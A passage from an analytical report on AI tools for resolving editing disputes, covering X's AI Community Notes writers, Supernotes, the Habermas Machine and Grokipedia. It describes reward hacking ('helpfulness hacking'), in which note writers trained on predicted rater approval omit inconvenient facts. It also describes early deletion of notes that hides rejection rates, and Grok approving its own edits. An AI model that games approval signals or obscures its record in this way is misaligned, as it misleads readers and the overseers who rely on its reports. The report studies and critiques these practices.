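| Li and Bakker: all notes on the bot's posts that X displayed | 13.07% of 1,614 | 18.02% of 1,332 |
| R Street: all notes on any post that X displayed | 18.0% of 31,464 | 8.9% of 392,451 |
| R Street: notes with a final verdict that were helpful | 88.8% of 6,391 | 68.5% of 51,248 |

R Street's second row shows the opposite of Li and Bakker's result, largely because it compares notes on different posts. AI note writers work from feeds of posts that users have already flagged. Human notes include many on obscure posts that few people will ever rate, and 17.6% of all human notes argue that a post is not misleading, which AI notes can't do. Li and Bakker's human notes were all on posts that had attracted enough attention to reach their bot.

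The 88.8% figure excludes the four-fifths of AI notes that never received a verdict because too few people rated them or the ratings were too polarised, so it is not an accuracy rate. R Street treats the notes with verdicts as a fair guide to quality. They are probably some guide, but a note on a popular post with an obvious error is more likely to get a verdict than one on a murky political claim.

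The political results are still encouraging. X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones, so AI writers may be finding wording that both sides can accept. They may also be choosing easier political claims. Comparing AI and human notes on the same political posts would help separate these explanations.

### False notes that raters stopped

Raters have caught some bad mistakes. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review analysis, describes a note that dated an incident to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Another called Trump a private citizen during his second term. Raters kept both notes from appearing.

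A third error did more damage even though X never displayed the note. In October 2025 the AI note writer Zesty Walnut Grackle wrongly claimed that a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. Contributors could see the proposed note, and screenshots of it spread, prompting a since-deleted post by Senator Ted Cruz and accusations that MSNBC had manipulated its coverage. The bot later corrected the error. Human approval controls what appears under a post, but it can't stop people from sharing a draft as if it were a finding. A large "unapproved draft" label across every proposed note might reduce this problem, since it would show up in screenshots.

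These cases show that raters can catch errors, but not how many they miss. To find out, researchers would have to check a random sample of the AI notes that X displayed. Li and Bakker measured raters' approval, and so did R Street, but approval is only a partial substitute for that check.

### How few writers produce the notes

Zesty Walnut Grackle was already the most prolific contributor in autumn 2025. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes from the bot since 1 September, of which 174 (15%) were rated helpful. The second most successful contributor, a person, had a higher share rated helpful (105 of 443, or 24%) but ranked lower because they wrote far fewer notes.

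At that time, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to CJR. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. That share excludes notes that people and bots proposed but X did not display.

Indicator described the new fact-checkers as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but by the following month X itself was the largest of them. Miller and colleagues report that their own AI system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes between 2 and 29 June 2026. It runs through several accounts and follows the same rules as other bots.

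X says on its help page that Community Notes "do not represent X's viewpoint" and that its teams cannot edit them. That may still be literally true, but it is an odd description of a system in which the company's software writes most of what readers see. If the Community Writer had a consistent blind spot, raters could reject its bad notes, but they couldn't vote for the notes it failed to write unless someone else wrote them. X has released the code so that outsiders can inspect it or build a rival. These protections are useful as long as enough people and independent bots keep writing notes.

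### Training a writer on raters' votes

The Community Writer uses a version of Grok that X trained on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. This is close to a proposal in Li, De and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, some of whom work on Community Notes. They call it reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict how different kinds of raters would rate a note.
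2. Have the writing model draft a note.
3. Use the reward model to predict a set of ratings from people with varied viewpoints.
4. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected helpfulness score, i_n, as the bridging algorithm would.
5. Adjust the writing model so that drafts with high expected scores become more likely.

Ordinary training on human feedback often relies on a small group of paid labellers who choose between two answers. Li and colleagues' version would draw on a much larger, politically mixed community and penalise notes that appeal only to one side. Both features are advantages for a model that writes public corrections.

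But nothing in these steps checks whether a note is true. Suppose a post says that crime in a city doubled last year. One draft replies that crime rose by 12% overall and robbery by 40%. A second draft leaves out robbery, which the mayor's supporters would rather not read about. In the simplified version of the formula, where i_n is the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings minus 0.5, the scores might be:

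| Draft | Mayor's critics | Mayor's supporters | Expected i_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes robbery | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Leaves it out | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Training would favour the second draft, although the first tells readers more. The second would earn the same reward if the 12% were wrong, as long as raters didn't notice. Li and colleagues call this kind of problem "helpfulness hacking" and warn that it could get worse as models become better at assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim.

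The bridging rule gives some protection against false notes that favor one party, because the other party has a reason to check them. It gives much less protection against errors that neither side minds, such as a misread table in a medical study, or against omissions that make everyone more comfortable.

Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. This is only partly reassuring, because the study predates AI note writers on X, and the people who wrote those notes had not trained on millions of ratings. Raters' approval can be a good sign of accuracy, but it becomes less reliable when note writers optimise for it. Experts could test for this by checking displayed notes without knowing who wrote them, and seeing whether the notes with the highest predicted scores are still the most accurate.

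Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one model argue against a note, looking for misused sources and contrary evidence, while another defends it. The rater would then at least see the missing robbery figure before voting. They also recommend rewarding unusual approaches so that a model trained to write notes does not settle on one bland, inoffensive style.

### Supernotes

A model can also combine notes that people have already written. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Supernotes* that for 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note got enough support to appear. They thought some of these notes failed because they gave only part of the answer or had a partisan tone.

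For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate Supernotes from different selections of the existing notes. A separate model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicted how individual raters would vote on each candidate from each rater's leniency and position on the viewpoint line. The system drew a random "jury" of these simulated raters and put their predicted votes through the Community Notes formula. It discarded candidates that were opinionated, too long or contained new links, then chose the one with the highest score.

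The simulated jury predicted real raters' preferences fairly well. On past posts, it picked the note that real raters had scored highest 70% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would. This fell to 49% when there were more than three notes to choose from.

De and colleagues then showed 42 Americans, split equally between left and right, Supernotes alongside the best existing note on each of 100 posts. The participants didn't know which was which and preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a smaller follow-up, people preferred the summary the simulated jury chose to a random AI summary 61.5% of the time, so the simulated votes improved on summarising alone.

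The selection of posts favoured the Supernotes, however, because the researchers included a post only if their model expected the Supernote to beat the best existing note and score above 0.40. When they calculated scores from the participants' ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32, which was higher than the existing notes' 0.24 but below the 0.40 that the model had expected them to exceed and that X requires.

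An example in the paper also shows the difference between merging notes and checking them. A post said that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note said he had no authority to cancel debt, and cited a report on the Supreme Court's student loan ruling. The Supernote repeated this more politely, saying that the ruling indicated he could not cancel *medical* debt unilaterally. A ruling on student loans may or may not settle that question. The system checked that the link worked and had appeared in an earlier note, but not whether the source supported the claim, which De and colleagues list as future work.

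### Decisions that models make before and during the vote

A simulated jury chooses which candidate note people get to rate, so it does more than save time. The Community Writer makes several decisions of this kind.

Over the 28 days in June, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. A model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note passed 116,649 of them to the AI writers, which drafted notes for 76,787. Further models rejected most of the drafts, and the system submitted notes on 8,981 posts. Human raters then decided which of these notes appeared, and rated notes on 946 of the posts helpful.

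Most of the other posts probably didn't need a note, and some may have received one through a smaller feed. But the first filter also excluded posts that did need one. The largest feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote notes that X displayed, and filtering reduced that to 55.8%. The model therefore ruled out about a quarter of the posts in the feed where people went on to write a successful note.

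The filter may also worsen the bridging rule's weakness. X rarely displays notes on the most divisive subjects, so a model trained on past results could learn to avoid those subjects altogether, leaving raters no chance to show that its predictions were wrong.

After notes are submitted, another model monitors their ratings and deletes those it predicts will fail. It checks every 60 seconds and can act after as few as three ratings if its confidence is very high. Human contributors can delete their own notes too, but few can forecast the vote and withdraw a note within a minute. Deletion also makes the Community Writer's rejection rate look lower, because many notes disappear before raters can reject them as "not helpful". To account for this, Miller and colleagues also report a combined rate for rejected and deleted notes.

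Community Notes remains at level 3 for the notes that X displays, since each one still needs human approval. For the notes X doesn't display, models now make many of the decisions, usually by predicting what raters would have said. A simple check would be to hold a full vote on a random sample of the rejected drafts and the notes that models predicted would fail. If raters liked many of them, X would know its filters were too strict.

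### Rater workload

X has a good reason for filtering because volunteers have limited time. Among notes that still need more ratings, 54% have fewer than the ten they effectively need. R Street estimates that people spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, assuming a minute and a half per rating. They spent about 6,900 of those hours rating notes as unnecessary.

AI notes nevertheless seem to use raters' time efficiently. R Street counted 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human one, though some of that gap may exist because human notes had longer to collect ratings. Miller and colleagues similarly found that the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of displayed notes. Early deletion contributes to this because deleted notes stop receiving ratings.

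R Street would go further and send raters first to notes by writers with good records. It identified 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings and projected that 6,193 of them would be rated helpful if more people rated them. This optimistically assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that got enough ratings for a verdict. The policy would also direct even more attention to a few successful bots, though R Street itself worries about how much depends on them.

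It also proposes adding AI raters, trained to represent different political viewpoints and given less weight than people. This would change the system much more than adding AI writers did, because a note could cross the threshold on the strength of models' votes. If the AI writers and raters had learned from the same data, they would probably miss the same errors. AI raters that only decided which notes people should look at first would save time without voting on what appears.

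### Whether bots are displacing human writers

R Street found no sign that AI notes were driving human contributors away. Humans wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout its study. But the study ended in March 2026, when AI wrote 12.7% of the month's notes, well before bots wrote more than half of the notes displayed.

Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The number of displayed notes per day rose by 86.0% between September 2025, just before the first AI note writer arrived, and September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by AI. They infer that on the first group of posts, people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some people, but others may have given up because a bot always proposed a note before they could.

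The growth figure is some evidence that AI notes displaced human ones. For every 100 notes that X displayed before AI note writers arrived, it displayed 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, as it had in June, everyone else, including the other bots, produced about 89. Human contributors would then have had fewer notes displayed than before. This estimate is rough, because the June share may not have held until September and people may have left for unrelated reasons, but it fits poorly with the idea that AI notes only added to the human ones.

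Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, told Indicator that people "clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of them on X. He added that the program's most active contributors had asked for new features for the AI writers. Readers benefit if a good note appears on a post that would otherwise have had none. But the number of AI notes can also grow because bots submit more of them, so the growth doesn't prove that people prefer them.

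X would lose some kinds of knowledge if people stopped writing notes. Li and colleagues expect people to remain better at breaking news, niche subjects and understanding how others will read a post. AI notes also depend on human reporting, and the outlets they cite most include Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes. The 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) saw AI note writers as support for their work, not a replacement.

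X could lose raters too. R Street points out that the main reward for rating well is earning the right to write notes, which is worth less if a bot has usually written one already. Miller and colleagues expect the opposite effect, because people enjoy rating notes that X later displays. Of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that X displayed, compared with 17% for the top human writers. X could see which effect is stronger by tracking whether new contributors keep rating after their first few months, especially on subjects where bots write most of the notes.

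## The Habermas Machine, a model that drafts group statements

The Habermas Machine uses the opinions of people who disagree to draft a statement that all of them might endorse, whereas Community Notes has strangers rate a finished text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested the machine on political questions with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

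The machine is a mediator at level 3 because it proposes a text that the group can reject. That makes it an obvious candidate for Wikipedia's talk pages. But it is designed to produce wording that the participants will accept, while Wikipedia's editors are supposed to follow reliable sources.

### How the machine works

A group usually has five members, who never speak to each other. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

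1. Private opinions. Each person has five minutes to write a short paragraph on a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. Candidate statements. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. Predicted rankings. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the 16 candidates.
4. Simulated election. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
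5. Real vote. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The participants rank these, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Critiques. Each person privately writes what they think of the winning statement.
7. Revision. The machine uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the group ranks those too. Finally, each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

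Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The first learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second from earlier participants' rankings. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election did the most to win people's endorsement. The text of Supernotes is chosen in a similar way, by simulating raters' votes.

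### A small election

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are discussing the voting age, and the first model has written only three candidates:

- A: The voting age should fall to 16 for every election.
- B: Sixteen-year-olds should vote in local elections first, with a review before any further change.
- C: The voting age should stay at 18.

The second model predicts these rankings:

| Participant | First | Second | Third |
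|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | A | C |
| Cara | C | B | A |

Each statement has one first choice, so counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs:

A against B: Ben and Cara prefer B, so B wins 2–1.

B against C: Ana and Ben prefer B, so B wins 2–1.

A against C: Ana and Ben prefer A, so A wins 2–1.

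B beats both of the others and wins. Sometimes no statement beats all the rest, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its narrowest win. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the candidates.

Cara might now object that even local elections are too big a first step, and Ana might ask for a date for the review. The machine could then write, "A few councils should let 16-year-olds vote in their next two elections, and Parliament should then review the results."

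A wrong prediction can change which statement wins. If the second model wrongly expects Ben to put A first and B second, A beats B 2–1 and wins, and the group may never see the statement Ben wanted. Tessler and colleagues warn in the later essay that such errors could mainly affect people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings. Wikipedia would need something like this, because many of its editors write in a second language.

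### The comparison with human mediators

For this test, the researchers recruited 439 people for 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each group as its mediator. The mediators were therefore ordinary participants, though they received training in writing group statements. All participants earned more than the living wage. Mediators also earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement, which could raise their pay by up to about 50%.

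In each round the group saw one statement from the machine and one from the human mediator, with no critique stage. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected the ratings, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, compared with several minutes for the human mediators.

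The machine's modest win over briefly trained amateurs doesn't show that it would beat a professional mediator or an experienced Wikipedia editor. But Chinchilla is very old, and a newer model with the same special training would probably do better. The training seems to matter, since Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their machine outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that had only received instructions.

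A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more logical and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by human mediators. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The closest support in the detailed results is that the panel thought the human mediators' statements were more likely to reflect the mediator's own opinion.

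### Changes in agreement and the treatment of minorities

In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check that they weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

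The researchers also asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position, such as "Taxes are too high". They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the two sides' shares. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 points (80% − 20%) and a three-to-two split scores 20, so one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% before the session to 38.6% after it.

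Agreement did not rise in 75 groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. That is good evidence that working on a shared statement increases agreement more than exposure to other people's views does. It may not matter much who writes the statement, because opinions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's text won.

The researchers estimated how much weight each group statement gave to the majority and the minority. They used software that turns a text's meaning into a list of numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes". Minorities made up 29% of the participants on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the critiques this rose to 0.36, so the revised statements slightly overweighted minority views. Opinion still shifted towards the majority more often (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than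 towards the minority (20% to 26%).

### The citizens' assembly test

The researchers then recruited 200 people who were representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These people met online for an hour a week for three weeks in spring 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again. On five questions, opinion across the groups also moved in a consistent direction:

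| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. All the groups used the machine, so the assembly can't show how much people's views would have changed after an hour's thought without it.

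On asylum, a minority view became a narrow majority view, so it matters whether the machine influenced people's views. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring, but the test measured only the general direction of the statements and could have missed subtler effects of emphasis or wording.

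### Objections and replies

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who never interact aren't deliberating. In Sætra's view, disagreements and emotional responses help people understand each other's values, and the machine removes them. Tessler partly conceded the point at a 2025 event, calling the approach "minimally deliberative", according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025). Tessler and colleagues reply in the later essay that privacy also helps, because people may be more honest when nobody is judging them. They add that a decision can affect many people who would never be included in a face-to-face meeting.

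Privacy would be a bigger drawback on Wikipedia. An editor who wants to reopen a question needs to know why the earlier editors settled it as they did, and a talk page records their arguments. If those editors had instead sent their opinions privately to a model, the record might contain only the compromise.

Sætra also objects that endorsing a statement isn't the same as understanding the other side. The study didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other more. In its surveys, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. But these self-reports are weak evidence that they understood those viewpoints. A better test would be to have participants explain the opposing view and have its supporters grade the explanation.

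Political theorists have made related criticisms. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives humans a secondary role. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. A blog post, *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), cites a Süddeutsche Zeitung article in which Habermas said the researchers had misunderstood his theory. That is a fair complaint about the name, but it has little bearing on whether the machine drafts useful statements.

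The objection most relevant to an encyclopedia is that a statement can win approval by being vague. *Agora* (2026), a project that teaches people to find consensus, gives the example "the wage should be fair", which may have high support because it commits nobody to a figure. Tessler and colleagues say the machine's statements were informative in small groups, but accept that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements". They suggest having small groups agree on statements first, then looking for agreement between the groups, so people can inspect the result at each stage.

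Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vagueness really does win support. They measured a statement's ambiguity by asking raters whether particular cases were consistent with it. If x is the average judgement, from 0 for no to 1 for yes, then:

disagreement = 4 · x · (1 − x)

Suppose the case is a job that pays £12 an hour. If half the raters think this wage is consistent with "the wage should be fair", x is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum. If all the raters agree that it violates "the wage should be at least £15 an hour", x and the score are both 0. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over many cases.

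Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to win broader support in two large public discussions, but found no such relationship. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The result is preliminary because their automated method uses simulated raters, which they have checked against people's judgements in only one subject area. Even an occasional vague compromise on Wikipedia, such as "the policy had mixed results", could end an argument while telling readers almost nothing.

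### Later experiments and a field use

Later studies have mostly tested other ways for AI to help groups, so they don't directly replicate the original result. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put a model into live discussions. In their main study, 225 groups of three divided money between charities, with five minutes to talk each time. Each group had one discussion without AI, one with a model that summarised, and one with a model that asked questions when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

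Neither AI facilitator significantly increased consensus. There was little room for improvement, since the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 after its discussion. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But participation did not become more balanced, and people sent slightly fewer messages (14 per discussion, compared with 15).

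The facilitators also changed some of the decisions. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising model and 5.5 points lower with the questioning one. Judging by the transcripts, the models seem to have given unusual proposals more prominence by repeating them. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory, but it suggests that even a model at level 2, which summarises a dispute, can influence the result. On a talk page, a summary could give one editor's odd suggestion the same standing as a well-sourced proposal.

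Hale and Gratch (2026) studied a more heated kind of dispute in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. A human seller and a buyer played by GPT-4o argued over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. The disputes had no mediator, a human crowdworker as mediator, or an AI mediator that used two versions of GPT-5.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
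| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human crowdworker | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. But sellers' messages contained less negative emotion after the AI mediator spoke, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

Trade-offs are a poor way to write an article. If one editor accepts a doubtful casualty figure in return for the removal of a loaded adjective, both may be satisfied, but the article will still contain a doubtful figure. Trade-offs make sense in a dispute about a jersey, where the buyer can give up an apology in exchange for a refund.

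The most encouraging experiment used AI before the discussion began. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them reflect on the question without steering them towards an answer. Their groups scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality, which covers things like reasons and respect for counterarguments. The improvement was fairly small (about 0.3 standard deviations) but largest in groups that disagreed. This approach avoids Sætra's main objection because people still argue with each other. It would also fit Wikipedia's rules better than generated comments do, if editors wrote their own arguments afterwards.

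*Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, noting that the Habermas Machine speeds up the mediator's work but still requires people to read, write and come back. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Shao replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with an AI agent that started from that person's initial answer. In the most closely matched comparisons, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. The agents' consensus also didn't indicate whether a group had the right answer.

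*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) field-tested a related method with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. The researchers used two bridging methods, including the Community Notes formula, to find statements with support on every side. GPT-4 models combined these into clearer texts, which human experts reviewed before the participants voted again. The final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders, had at least 84% support on each side.

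That result is impressive in the middle of a war, and it suggests that the approach can work when the stakes are high. But peacebuilders are presumably more willing than most people to look for common ground, and there was no comparison group. Participants' agreement is also a sensible test for these statements because they expressed shared demands, but an encyclopedia article on the same war would need a different test.

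### When everyone agrees on something false

Suppose three editors are arguing about a sentence in an article on the Great Wall of China. One wants to call it "the only human-made structure visible from the Moon". Another thinks "only" goes too far, and the third just wants a shorter sentence. The Habermas Machine might propose:

"The Great Wall is one of the few human-made structures visible from the Moon."

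All three could endorse this sentence even though it is false. The second model would correctly predict their support, the sentence would win the election, and nobody would criticise it in the next round. Good sources explain that the wall is long but too narrow to see from the Moon with the naked eye.

The machine worked as designed. Tessler and colleagues say that it does not check facts and that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Their citizens' assembly also omitted the usual stage where experts give evidence. On Wikipedia, any editor could overturn the three editors' agreement by citing a reliable source. Requiring a citation might not be enough to catch the mistake, because a citation checker like SIDE could find one of the many websites that repeat the myth.

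Conversely, if two of the editors read a good source and change their minds but the third refuses, an accurate sentence may win less support than a compromise such as "The wall may be visible from the Moon." A system that seeks everyone's endorsement gives the third editor's refusal some weight, even when no source supports it.

Wikipedia's due weight policy raises a similar difficulty. Suppose two of five editors favour a theory that only 1 in 20 reliable sources supports. A statement that represented the editors proportionally would give the theory 40% of the weight, while one that followed the sources would give it about 5%. The machine's tendency to favour minorities after the critique stage would make this worse. That tendency is good in a citizens' assembly, where each participant's opinion counts, but the policy requires fairness to published views, not to whoever joins the discussion.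 Otherwise, supporters of a fringe theory could gain space in the article by recruiting a few friends. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the machine assumes people state their opinions sincerely.

The later essay suggests giving participants an AI assistant that draws on a vetted set of sources, or letting them challenge each other's factual claims in a side discussion modelled on Community Notes. Wikipedia editors could safely choose among candidate statements if a person or model had first removed every one that the sources contradict. If they voted before the source check, they might already be attached to a false sentence and see the check as an attack on their compromise. In either order, the result would only be as good as the source check, which would face the problems of paywalls, missing books and disputed meanings described earlier.

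Some Wikipedia disputes can be settled mainly by finding what the participants will accept. When reliable sources support several wordings equally well, editors lose little by choosing the one that most of them accept. The machine could also list what they agree on and where they still differ, which Tessler and colleagues count as a form of common ground.

The Habermas Machine might be most useful for writing the opening question of a request for comment. Im and colleagues found that unclear or slanted questions were one reason these discussions failed. Editors on both sides could object to drafts until the machine produced a question that each side considered fair. Their endorsement would be the right test, because writing the question doesn't require deciding who is correct. The wider community would then answer it in public, using sources.

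## Grokipedia, where a model approves or rejects the edits

People can only suggest edits to Grokipedia. Grok, the language model built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), writes the articles, proposes many of the edits itself and approves or rejects every one. With the Habermas Machine, by contrast, the people whose opinions it summarises have the final vote.

Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. Paoli (2025) reports in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* that Musk wanted a rival to Wikipedia, which he had called woke and an extension of "mainstream media propaganda". Adair (2026) points out in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk still trusted Wikipedia enough to have Grok copy hundreds of thousands of its articles. Wikipedia's licence allows this.

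Grok rewrote some of the copied articles and left others unchanged. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that it was more likely to rewrite articles that had many references or whose Wikipedia editors had recently been undoing each other's work. From the start, then, Grok's wording tended to replace people's wording where people disagreed.

### The path of a suggestion

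DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, describe how a reader's correction gets into an article:

1. The reader highlights a passage and proposes a change through a form.
2. The suggestion joins a queue with the label "in review".
3. Grok approves or rejects it. According to Hadad and colleagues, Grok also explains its decision.
4. If Grok approves the suggestion, the article changes and the label becomes "implemented".
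5. The suggestion and its outcome stay in the article's public log.

A Wikipedia editor whose change is reverted can argue for it on the talk page and bring in outsiders. On Grokipedia, the only obvious recourse is to suggest the change again. Grokipedia's process is nominally level 4, a decision subject to appeal, but in practice it is close to level 5 because Grok also reviews the second suggestion.

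Most suggestions aren't really disputes. In DiResta and Robertson's data, 97% were tagged "UPDATE_INFORMATION", which they treat as marking factual corrections. A tag that broad could also cover an argument over whether to write "riots" or "protests", but much of Grok's work seems to be routine updating. Its record therefore provides little evidence of how it would handle the kind of question that Wikipedia's editors take to a request for comment.

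### Grok reviews its own suggestions

CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis of Grokipedia edits from the first few months by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University. Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of people's. The median decision took about three minutes.

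Suppose that Grok makes 750 out of 1,000 suggestions and people make the other 250. At those rates:

accepted from Grok = 750 × 2/3 = 500

accepted from people = 250 × 0.70 = 175

About 74% of the accepted changes (500 out of 675) would get into the encyclopedia without a person having either proposed or reviewed them.

Some of Grok's decisions look like good editing. When the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters because of his "sexually exploitative rhetoric", Grok suggested adding the incident to her article, then rejected its own suggestion for favouring "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance". Many Wikipedia editors would also have left it out.

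Grok rejects a third of its own suggestions, but that rate doesn't show whether it rejects the right ones, because a reviewer that accepted two-thirds of them at random would have the same record. The similar rates for Grok's and people's suggestions also don't show that it treats both fairly, because the people's suggestions included spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles. A proper test would have experienced editors judge a sample of suggestions without seeing Grok's verdicts.

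On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a new batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files. The new batch mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the suggestion, but the example shows the risk of having one model both propose and review edits. If Grok proposed the sentence because it hadn't read the new files, it might well approve the sentence for the same reason. On Wikipedia, the person who checks an edit usually knows different things from the person who made it.

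### Errors and sources

Some of Grokipedia's failures come from the model and would be less common with a better one, but others come from the company that runs it and could continue however much Grok improved.

Most of the factual errors come from the model. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, found two Grokipedia articles about himself. One had merged him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other was about the right man, but Adair counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words, even though Grokipedia labels its articles "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's 700-word article on him had no errors.

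Only seven of the 32 errors were hallucinations, details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. Larry Sanger's *Grokipedia: a first look* had identified another cause in the first version of Grokipedia. Sanger traced several inaccuracies to bad sources and complained that Grok accepted a source's claims even when another source contradicted them. He suggested that Grok list the points on which it had low confidence and ask people who know the subject about them. That would be a good use of a model, though Grok would then be flagging points for people to decide instead of deciding them itself.

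In other cases the source was fine but didn't support the sentence. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's text and added a claim that her father died in May 2021. The citation led to a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that Vice published in 2017. A citation checker like the ones Wikipedia's volunteers have built should catch this easily.

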